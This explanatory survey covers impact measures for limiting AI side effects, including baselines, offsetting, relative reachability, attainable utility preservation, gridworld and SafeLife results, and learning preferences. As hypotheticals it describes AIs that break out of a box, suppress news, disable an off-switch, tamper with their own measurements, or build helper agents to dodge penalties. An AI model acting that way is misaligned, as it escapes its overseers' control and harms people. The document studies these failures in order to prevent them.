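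To avoid this, a designer can compare the office with a prediction of how it would look now if the robot had never acted. The phone is missing from the prediction too, so the robot has no reason to retrieve it. But the box has not moved in the prediction, so a robot that earns its reward at the moment of delivery could collect the reward and then carry the box back to match the prediction. This is called offsetting, and it can have much more serious results. In an example from *low impact*, an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's annual death statistics the same as before.

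Some offsetting is desirable, though. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives the example of an agent that opens a door to go to the shop and should close it as it leaves, undoing its own action. Whether undoing something is good depends on whether it was part of the task, so Krakovna suggests using the task reward to protect the result. If the robot earns reward in every state where the box is at the far wall, it loses reward by carrying the box back. Naiff and Goel add that undoing a change made long ago may cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

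Another possible baseline is what would happen if the robot did nothing from now on. At each step, the designer compares this with the result of the robot's action. A delivered box stays delivered when the robot stops, so the robot has no reason to carry it back. However, this baseline treats stopping as harmless, whatever it leads to. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing means crashing. By this measure, the crash has no impact, but steering safely round the bend does.

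Delayed effects need special treatment under this baseline. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. Once the vase is falling, it will break whether or not the agent acts, so the break adds nothing to the penalty. Designers therefore predict what will happen if the agent does nothing after letting go, and compare this with what would have happened if it had held on. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase at the moment it lets go.

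Penalizing predicted effects in advance also has a drawback, as another of Krakovna's examples shows. A car has to drive along a straight road with a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car has accelerated, it will hit the pedestrian unless it brakes. It is therefore penalized for the collision as soon as it accelerates, even if it later stops. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty, while braking probably would. If the baseline is instead the world in which the car never set off, the pedestrian is unharmed in that baseline, so the car has a reason to brake. Krakovna favours a version of this baseline, combined with a task reward that discourages the bad kind of offsetting.

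### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein were considering an AI that might be able to take over the world, so they needed far more than five features. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. To define this world precisely, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI estimates what the world would be like in each case.

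Comparing the two cases in complete detail would be useless. Any world that contains the running AI has zero probability under ¬X, and even a trivial action eventually changes the positions of particles everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world w by a list of measurements, V_w, and treat worlds with the same measurements as equivalent. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect that constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions if not billions of measurements, and they call the approach "twenty billion questions". The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of measurements:

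R = maximum over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

This is probably the closest a proposed impact measure comes to an exhaustive list, but unlike a value map, it can include things nobody cares about, such as the brightness of the South Pole. The idea is that if the measurements are varied enough, an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially, as it does in the full value table, but here that is an advantage because nobody has to judge the combinations, and the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

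For the same reason, the measurements don't have to be precisely defined. A designer could define the closing numbers of the stock exchange as the output of a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, but its output would still give the AI one more thing to keep the same, which is the measurement's only purpose. Nobody has to take accurate readings either, because the AI uses its own best estimates. A value map that defines "vase" wrongly may leave the real vase unprotected, whereas a badly defined measurement here is just a different constraint among billions.

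Designers have to leave out measurements that depend too directly on whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. They can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to stand out from ordinary variation.

That tolerance for small differences makes the scheme unsuitable for protecting a vase. Breaking the vase would have no noticeable effect on the air pressure in Dhaka, so the office robot could do it with almost no penalty. Using only the five office features wouldn't help, because they are so predictable that any definite change, including delivering the box, would take R to 1. R can't go higher, because it is a difference between two probabilities, so further damage wouldn't add to the penalty. The general formula was supposed to have a penalty with no upper limit.

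With a long list of unpredictable measurements, taking the maximum causes the opposite problem. Twenty yes-or-no measurements, each as unpredictable as a coin toss when the AI is off, have 1,048,576 possible combinations, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI fixes the values of ten measurements, the combinations that remain possible each have a probability of one in 1,024. R is then only about 0.001, although the AI controls half the list. Adding up the differences across all the combinations and halving the result would give 0.999. In his 2012 post, Armstrong had considered adding up the differences, and according to the later paper, "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. The idea of using many varied measurements doesn't depend on this formula.

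Even a better formula would not stop an AI that had already taken over, because the AI could set the measurements to whatever values it liked. Armstrong and Levinstein say the purpose is to catch the AI before it makes sweeping changes. According to the 2012 post, an AI might also tamper with how it learns the measurements, for instance by interfering with the reported size of an economy.

An impact penalty that works also makes it hard for the AI to do anything useful. One solution in the paper is to leave the AI's answers out of the impact calculation, so that it can give advice but has no incentive to gain influence in other ways. The advice itself could still be dangerous.

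A more elaborate solution uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One provides the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each considers only the case where the other is off. The laser would miss in that case anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs therefore give correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. This doesn't work if the AIs are robots that can move around and see that the other is running.

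### Holding the world on its path

Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in the first comment on the 2012 post. He predicted that the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects, small disturbances that grow into large ones. This would keep the world as close as possible to the path it would have taken without the AI. He called a huge penalty over the state of the world "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power".

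Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the task score runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. Designers would only need a measure that reliably gives large-scale nanotechnology a penalty above 1 while leaving some useful plans below it. The commenter thought this would be fairly easy for an AI in a sealed box if the measure covered only the world outside over the next hour, though it was less clear what anyone could do with such a limited AI.

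Yudkowsky didn't think this dealt with butterfly effects. In his example, a boxed AI answers a mathematical question with "yes", and seeing the answer makes someone sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida in a way that looks as much like a hurricane as possible.

The other commenter answered that the penalty depends on what the AI believes. If it can't tell which sneezes prevent hurricanes, its estimate of the chance of a hurricane is about the same whether or not somebody sneezes. Armstrong and Levinstein reason similarly. They imagine an AI that serves breakfast to an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They argue that this should count as low impact, because many minor things could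 have swung the election.

This answers the hurricane example as long as the AI can't predict the weather that well. It is less reassuring if the AI's predictions keep improving, because the AI would foresee more of its accidental effects and have more to cancel. Depending on the AI's beliefs also creates a loophole, and *low impact* asks whether the AI could release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI could also have an incentive to alter its model of the world so that it believes its impact is low.

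The argument about doing nothing also holds only if doing nothing carries a small penalty. When the baseline is a world where the AI never came on, simply being on might have an impact, because people may notice the AI and talk about it. Suppose the penalty is 0.9 if the AI does nothing further, but 0.3 if it suppresses the news. The AI then has a reason to suppress the news even if that doesn't help with its task. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest hiding the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is active, which would remove much of this penalty. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies when doing nothing carries a large penalty and the AI can make the world look more like the baseline, but it doesn't show that every penalty on change leads to a grab for power.

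### Which changes count as large

A measure that ignores values altogether can rank changes absurdly. Naiff and Goel discuss an example that Armstrong published in 2021, in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will cause significant deviations in the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human being would be a trivial change compared with the mass displaced.

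If impact is mass multiplied by distance moved, an AI that minimised it would sacrifice any number of people to correct the Earth's orbit. Eight billion people weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms and the Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴, so carrying everybody 1,000 kilometres has the same impact as shifting the Earth by less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

Naiff and Goel conclude that measuring impact requires specifying what is relevant to humans. Even the twenty billion questions involve this choice, because someone has to decide that the measurements include stock prices and not the positions of planets in a billion years. How the measurements' possible values are divided determines which differences are too small to count. Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a version that uses human values more openly. It checks whether switching on the AI makes much difference to any of a large set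 of utility functions, which ideally includes everything humans may care about.

The same issue came up in the comments on Krakovna's post. Armstrong argued that an impact measure has to include the information that killing a pedestrian is bad, while making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that a measure of lost options could distinguish these cases, because a death removes more options. She wanted to use as little information about meaning as possible, but agreed that using none was unlikely to work.

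Judging the size of a change may still be easier than judging its value. Naiff and Goel point out that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a large change. When they disagree about size, a cautious designer can use the largest figure anyone gives. If one of the two people who share the office thinks a stain on the rug is minor and the other thinks it is serious, the robot can treat it as serious. Overestimating an impact usually makes the robot somewhat less useful but doesn't cause harm, so the figures can be rougher than those in a value map. A measure can also use features nobody values for their own sake, as long as disturbing them tends to disturb things people do value.

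In the five-feature office, even rough weights would be enough. Suppose a broken vase counts as 5, a moved chair counts as 0.1 and the moved box still counts as 1. With μ at 1, going through the vase scores 3.6, the long way round scores 6 and pushing the chair aside scores 7.9, so the robot pushes the chair aside. But somebody had to supply the 5 and the 0.1. These are much like the weights in a value map, except that they don't reflect whether a change is an improvement. The robot would receive the same penalty for cleaning a dirty rug as for dirtying a clean one.

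*Low impact* suggests also using the measure to sort a plan's effects by size and show the largest to the AI's operators. The owner of the office would then judge a few effects of one plan instead of valuing all 1,500 features in advance. With equal weights, though, the broken vase would rank no higher than the moved chair, and the list would omit any effect that no feature describes, such as the wrong person reading a page.

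## Preserving what can still be done

With equal weights, breaking a vase counts as much change as moving a chair. But the robot can push the chair back and can't mend the vase, and nobody has to assign weights to know that. Several impact measures use this difference by penalising an agent for what it can no longer do or bring about after it has acted.

The simplest approach penalises an agent that can't get back to the baseline state. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so an agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The approach also fails when the task itself needs an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues noted in a later paper that the agent would get the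 same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

### Counting the states within reach

Relative reachability, the measure proposed in the 2018 paper, looks at every state the agent might want to get to. Let N be the number of time steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the fastest route. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = γᴺ

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can never get to y, the reachability is 0. If s is the actual state and b is the baseline, the penalty is

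d(s; b) = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The formula averages how much harder each possible state of the environment has become to reach, ignoring any that have become easier.

This can be worked out by hand for the example office, where the straight route takes 4 seconds and breaks the vase, and the detour takes 10. Each state records only which side of the room the robot is on and whether the vase is whole, so there are four states. The robot can break the vase only by going straight across, and after that every crossing takes 4 seconds. Let γ be 0.99 per second and the baseline be a robot that stays at the start with the vase whole.

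| State to reach | From the baseline | After the detour | After the straight route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, vase whole | 1 | 0.904 | 0 |
| Far wall, vase whole | 0.904 | 1 | 0 |
| Start, vase broken | 0.923 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Far wall, vase broken | 0.961 | 0.923 | 1 |
| Penalty | | 0.033 | 0.476 |

The detour has a small penalty because the robot would need time to get back. Breaking the vase has a larger penalty because it makes two of the four states permanently unreachable. If the robot's objective is its task score minus β times the penalty, the straight route scores 9.6 − 0.476β and the detour scores 9 − 0.033β. The robot takes the detour for any β between about 1.4 and 270.

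With γ set to 1, only permanent losses count, and the penalties become 0 and 0.5. This also solves the blocked route, where a penalty that counted changes could never make the robot push a chair aside instead of breaking the vase. Pushing the chair has no penalty because the robot can push it back, so the robot spares the vase whenever β is above 1.2.

Comparing states one by one, as the formula does, matters. Krakovna and colleagues noted that if a simpler measure counted only the number of states an agent can reach, the agent could replace a dish of sushi with a vase and keep the total the same.

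The penalty grows with the damage, but more and more slowly. In an office with ten vases, each either whole or broken, breaking one puts half of the possible states out of reach, and breaking a second raises that to three-quarters. Breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001 to the penalty. A robot whose task required several irreversible changes would therefore have little reason to spare the next vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people, but this brings back part of the value map.

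### Random goals in place of states

Another approach monitors how well the agent could do at a few goals it isn't pursuing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, called it attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns a value Qᵢ(a) for each. This is the total reward it could collect under function i if it took action a and then acted as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

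penalty(a) = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(a) − Qₙ(nothing)|

The agent then maximises

R(a) − λ × penalty(a) ÷ scale

where R is the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is Q₁(nothing) + … + Qₙ(nothing). Dividing by the scale stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary rewards could be random numbers. To see why, we can give each of the four office states three random scores, one for each auxiliary reward. If the robot is patient enough that travel time hardly matters, the most it can attain under each reward is the score of the best state it can still reach.

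| Random goal | Start, whole | Far wall, whole | Start, broken | Far wall, broken | Best if the vase is whole | Best if it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A robot that takes the detour can still reach all four states, so its penalty is 0. The penalty for going through the vase is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5, or 0.21 after dividing by the scale of 2.4. The robot takes the detour if λ is above about 2.9. None of the three goals was designed with vases in mind, and the third adds nothing to the penalty because its best state has a broken vase. A random goal has an even chance of adding nothing for this reason, but the chance that five random goals all do so is 1 in 32.

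AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not count what an agent gains by disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can attain nothing if it does nothing, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can attain.

### Leaving the room fit for the next task

Krakovna and colleagues gave the idea a more principled basis in 2020. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore gave the agent extra reward for remaining able to do an unknown future task, which they modelled as reaching a state picked at random.

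On its own, this reward can lead to interference, such as taking food away from somebody who is eating so that it stays available for future tasks. To prevent this, the method imagines a reference agent that has done nothing so far, and gives credit for a future task only once both agents have completed it. When nothing happens by chance, the extra reward is

β × D × average over future tasks i of γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))

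Here Nᵢ is the number of steps needed to complete task i from the actual state s or the reference agent's state b. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If the food would have been eaten anyway, the reference agent can't do the tasks that need it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

In the office, the average is 0.947 if the robot stays put, 0.914 after the detour and 0.471 after the straight route. The detour falls short of staying put by 0.033 and the straight route by 0.476, the same as their relative reachability penalties. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the two methods always create the same incentives in environments without chance.

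### Results in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these methods in gridworlds, simulated rooms a few squares across where an agent moves one square at a time. The main comparison in the 2018 paper used three gridworlds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent can knock the dish off the belt on the way to its goal. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Box comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tests that DeepMind published in 2017. In it, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side.

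The researchers trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of penalty and baseline, and scored them from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the ideal. In Box, the simple penalty for being unable to return scored 0 with every baseline, because the agent can't restore the starting position whichever way it pushes the box. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1.

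The other two tests showed that a badly designed penalty can be worse than none. In Sushi, agents without a penalty scored 0.8, but agents with a relative reachability penalty that used the starting state as its baseline interfered and scored 0. In Vase, agents without a penalty scored 0.98. Agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty scored 0 when the baseline was a world where the agent had never acted, because they rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

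These scores somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each penalty, the researchers chose the strength β that did best on a score that counted the side effect and that the agent never saw. The owner of an office would have no such score for choosing β.

Turner and colleagues used five similar tests.

| What the agent should avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
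|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The table makes relative reachability look weaker than it is. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The version of AUP in the table also had a perfect model of each gridworld and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. The agents had 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, but as few as five were enough for the crate test.

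In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks method on Sushi, Box, a room with a vase in the agent's path, and two puzzles in which an agent collecting coins could get boxes permanently stuck. The figures below show the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
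| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the agent can no longer return to the starting state, whatever it does with the boxes. Rewarding it for being able to return therefore protects nothing. The future-tasks method protected everything when the computer could calculate it exactly, but a puzzle with three boxes and three coins was already too large for that. The researchers used the largest β that still let the agent do its task, so this time the tuning didn't depend on knowing about the side effect.

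### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test for measuring progress on side effects, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life. Its world is a large grid of cells that can come to life or die at each step, depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around, creating and destroying cells. In some tasks it earns reward for making grey cells in marked areas, and in others for removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells, which don't affect the reward. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in a gridworld, and one disturbed cell can set off changes that spread for a long time.

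Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number from which it could roughly rebuild the picture. That number became the auxiliary reward, without anyone choosing what it should mean. Another network learned over a million steps how much of this reward the agent could attain. The agent then trained on its task with the AUP penalty, usually for 3.9 million steps.

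The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the arrangement there would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm but without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the agent's without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Make grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
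| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Make grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

They also tested a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks where little changes by itself, this penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP in two and about as many in the third, but it earned less reward in all three. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. Preserving options therefore had its clearest advantage over counting changes when the environment changed on its own.

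The result is good evidence that a designer can reduce damage without listing what might be damaged. Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered or assigned them a value. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the reward the agent can attain under most reward functions, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage.

That explanation may be incomplete, because using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one. When the researchers used a random weighted sum of the picture's pixels as the auxiliary reward instead of the learned number, side effects fell only slightly in the three calmer tasks. They also wondered whether the penalty helped the agent learn its task, which would explain why the agent sometimes earned more reward than one without a penalty.

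The SafeLife results are far from showing that an agent could work safely in an office. Even in the best case, the agent with the penalty did more than a quarter as much damage as it would have done without it. The main tests used the same worlds the agent had trained in, eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds. The agent could also make mistakes over millions of steps, but a robot can't repeatedly damage an office while it learns. Green cells are plainly visible in the picture, but a picture of an office wouldn't show what the order of some papers means or why a door is open.

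### Harms that leave every option open

Exact relative reachability can't be computed for a real room. A room described by 1,500 yes-or-no features has about 10⁴⁵¹ possible states, and the 2018 method computes reachability between all pairs of states, about 10⁹⁰³ in total. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact method isn't tractable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a set of representative states.

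AUP needs only one set of values per auxiliary reward, but completely random rewards become less sensitive to lost states as the room grows. With four states, the best of four random scores between 0 and 1 averages 0.8, and it falls to 0.67 when a broken vase puts half the states out of reach. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 states, and losing half of them lowers the average best score by less than 0.001, because one of the remaining 512 will almost certainly score nearly as well. A useful auxiliary reward for a real room therefore has to give similar scores to similar states, as the compressed picture in SafeLife probably did.

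A more basic limitation is that an agent can do harm without losing any options. A robot that reads a confidential page can still do everything it could do before. If it locks the owner out for an afternoon, it can unlock the door at any time. If it can order a replacement vase from the same shop, breaking the one on the desk counts as reversible, even if that vase was a present from a friend who has died. A rule based on reversibility can also treat a harmless action as a serious loss, since burning a candy wrapper is as irreversible as burning a letter.

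These measures also depend on what the agent itself can do, which leaves a loophole if it can create other agents. Armstrong described this problem in 2020. AUP should discourage a robot from taking control of every lock in a building, because doing so would let the robot attain far more. But suppose the robot builds a helper that takes control of the locks and ignores any request from the robot. The robot's own abilities are the same as if it had done nothing, so its penalty stays low even though the helper controls the locks. If the helper's existence would change what the robot can attain, the robot can build it to cancel the change, for example by having the helper get in the robot's way.

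Closing the loophole would require counting the abilities of anything the agent creates, and the boundary between the agent and its creations is hard to define. A box-moving robot is unlikely to build a helper, but a software agent may be able to start another agent with a single command.

### Design choices that remain

A designer who adopts one of these measures still has to choose a baseline, a way to measure distance from it, and a strength for the penalty. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found unsolved problems with each choice.

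One concerns how to predict delayed effects. AUP usually predicts an action's effects as if the agent did nothing afterward. If the action is a jump, the prediction leaves out the landing, so AUP may penalize the agent for a fall it was going to prevent. Lindner and colleagues suggested predicting what the agent would actually do next.

Butterfly effects are another problem. If crossing a room alters next month's weather, a strong penalty on impact stops the agent from doing anything, and a weaker one may let it do damage. Lindner and colleagues favoured Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single predicted futures, but knew of no impact measure that had put it into practice.

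They also argued that the size of an effect is not enough information to set a penalty. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and gets a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that produces one tonne of poison over one that produces two tonnes of oxygen. Changing the penalty's strength doesn't fix this, because a weak penalty permits the poison and a strong one shuts the plant down. Penalizing effects by size would also discourage an agent from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so. AUP can distinguish good effects from bad ones if the auxiliary rewards reflect what people want, but someone has to write those rewards and could get them wrong.

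One of their proposals avoids some of this by having the agent treat a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer, instead of weighing the penalty by itself. The plant's operators would see that a planned reaction would have a large effect and could say whether they minded.

### Whether a measure can do without human values

Turner thinks much of this work starts from the wrong question. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argued that people find an event significant when it changes how well they can get what they want, which has little to do with how much the world has changed. Losing one's keys or being locked in a room barely alters the world but matters a great deal to that person. One commenter gave the reverse example of moving money from the Moon, where it is already out of reach, to Alpha Centauri. This is an enormous physical change, but it makes no difference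 to anyone who hoped to spend the money.

Another commenter objected that if impact depends on people's goals, an agent might need a detailed understanding of those goals to limit it. Turner answered that AUP doesn't have to measure impact on people directly. It compares what the agent could attain after acting with what it could attain after doing nothing, and he expects this to work for capable agents even with arbitrary goals. More power makes almost any goal easier to achieve, so when an agent gains a lot of power, the rewards it could attain change under nearly all goals. Penalizing those changes would discourage the agent from becoming dangerous, whatever the goals are.

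Krakovna doubted this in an online exchange with Turner. She argued that in the real world, random goals would mostly concern things like the positions of air molecules, so they would be a poor guide to what people care about. An agent that couldn't perceive molecules would have less of this problem, but it might also miss a poisonous gas. She concluded that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and completely free of human values. But she thought it only had to be easier to design than a full account of what people value, and that a broad sample of things people care about could be enough, with generalisation covering the rest. An agent might also infer some of what people value from how they have arranged a room. Turner replied that his version uses the agent's observations rather than descriptions of the world, so the molecules wouldn't affect it.

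The disagreement is partly about which harms to prevent. Turner's argument about power is plausible for an AI that might take over a building or a country, but breaking a vase hardly affects a robot's power. He began to avoid vase examples because he thought their popularity was a symptom of the wrong approach. For an office robot, though, a broken vase is the kind of harm to prevent, so Krakovna's standard is more useful.

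It also looks achievable. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent could first learn to handle vases, clean, and operate equipment, and then use these jobs as the auxiliary rewards in a more ambitious task. The designer would list jobs instead of objects, and one job can cover many features. If one of the jobs were "fetch the most urgent letter", shuffling the papers would make the robot worse at it, so nobody would have to list their order. The jobs also don't have to be exactly right. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong objective may sacrifice everything the objective omits, but a slightly wrong auxiliary reward only makes the penalty somewhat too high or too low.

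### Use with language-model agents

Most of this research dates from 2018 to 2021, and direct applications to language-model agents appear to be rare. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly dealt with these agents' risky actions during evaluation, for example by letting an agent use simulated tools. It also describes systems that check an agent's actions from outside, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. *HarvestBench* (2026) cites the reachability and attainable utility penalties but doesn't add one of its own. It tests whether language models will give up resources to avoid killing animals.

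The closest application comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They kept AUP's sum of absolute differences but replaced the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules. Each overseer scores a proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing, and the penalty adds up the differences. The strength of the penalty adjusts itself after each action:

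new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss is 1 if something bad happened and 0 if not, α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, each bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so λ stays level when one action in twenty goes wrong. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays at or below α if a high enough λ makes the agent safe. They also reported that weaker overseers restrained a deliberately misaligned coding agent.

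This removes the need to guess λ, which earlier versions of AUP left to the designer. However, the scores can measure anything, so the penalty no longer has to reflect lost options. The adjustment also works only if somebody or something notices each bad outcome. If the owner doesn't notice that the papers are in the wrong order, the loss is recorded as 0 and the penalty gets weaker.

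## Learning what matters from limited evidence

Krakovna's suggestion that a broad sample of human concerns could be enough relies on generalisation, or giving correct values to cases nobody has judged. If the office's owner tells a robot not to knock over the vase, the robot should also avoid knocking over the jug on the windowsill. It should still avoid knocking over the vase tomorrow, when the light is different and someone has moved the desk.

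### How many judgements are enough

Suppose the robot describes possible changes to the office, and the owner says whether they would mind each one. The robot has a fixed collection of H rules for predicting the answers, and it picks one that agrees with every answer so far. According to a standard result in learning theory, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that this rule will be wrong about no more than a fraction ε of new cases, as long as the number of answers is at least

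m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

In this formula, the number of answers depends on how many rules the robot has to choose between, and therefore on how complicated the right rule could be. It doesn't depend on the number of possible states. The table assumes that the owner wants to be 99% confident that the error rate is below 5%, and that each weight in a rule takes 8 bits.

| What a rule contains | Size of a rule | Answers needed | Time at ten seconds each |
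|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for 20 general features | 160 bits | about 2,300 | about 6 hours |
| Weights for 1,500 separate features | 12,000 bits | about 166,000 | about 19 days |
| A separate answer for every state | 2¹⁵⁰⁰ bits | more than 10⁴⁵² | cannot be done |

These are upper limits, so a robot may need far fewer answers. But the result holds only if one of the rules is right, which requires suitable features. If the features include "fragile", "holds liquid" and "belongs to someone", an answer about the vase also applies to the jug, whereas if each object has its own feature, the owner has to judge the jug separately.

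New cases also have to come from the same source as the ones the owner judged. The changes a robot meets while looking for the quickest route aren't a random selection, so its error rate may be well above 5%.

Few owners would sit through 2,300 questions, so researchers have looked for evidence that costs people less.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with the reward function, which every designer already supplies. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

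Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice chose her reward because it led to good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × score)

Here the score measures how good the resulting behaviour is in Alice's test setting, judged by w. β reflects her skill at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w.

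Suppose the designer of the office robot tested it in a room with a rug but no vase. She could have written a reward that sends the robot round the rug, which takes six extra seconds and reduces the reward by 0.6, or one that sends it straight across. She wrote the first. With β set to 2, the probability that she would do so is 0.94 if a clean rug is really worth 2, and 0.23 if it is worth nothing. A robot that began by treating these two values as equally likely should now be 80% sure that the rug matters. It has learned nothing about vases, because every possible weight on a vase leads to the same behaviour in a room without one.

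The robot also has to take this uncertainty into account when it plans. Say breaking the vase might be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. The straight route scores 9.6 on average and the detour scores 9, so a robot that maximises its average score breaks the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst case among the plausible weights. The straight route could score as little as −0.4, so the robot takes the detour.

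"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer tested the reward on a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then had to cross maps that were 5% lava. The method kept the robot out of lava much more reliably than taking the reward literally. It worked almost as well when the robot had no lava feature and saw each square only as 50 numbers. In that version, the designer fitted the reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the designer based the reward on those labels. It then had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and estimate how uncertain that sum was.

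That last result shows how much depends on the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would come close to the true reward. They also note that planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid good things it hasn't seen before, such as a giant pot of gold.

### The state of the room as evidence

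In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) inferred preferences from the state of the environment, which can be observed before anyone writes a reward. People have usually been living or working in a room before a robot arrives, so the room's state reflects what they want. Vases break easily, so an intact one in a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to break it.

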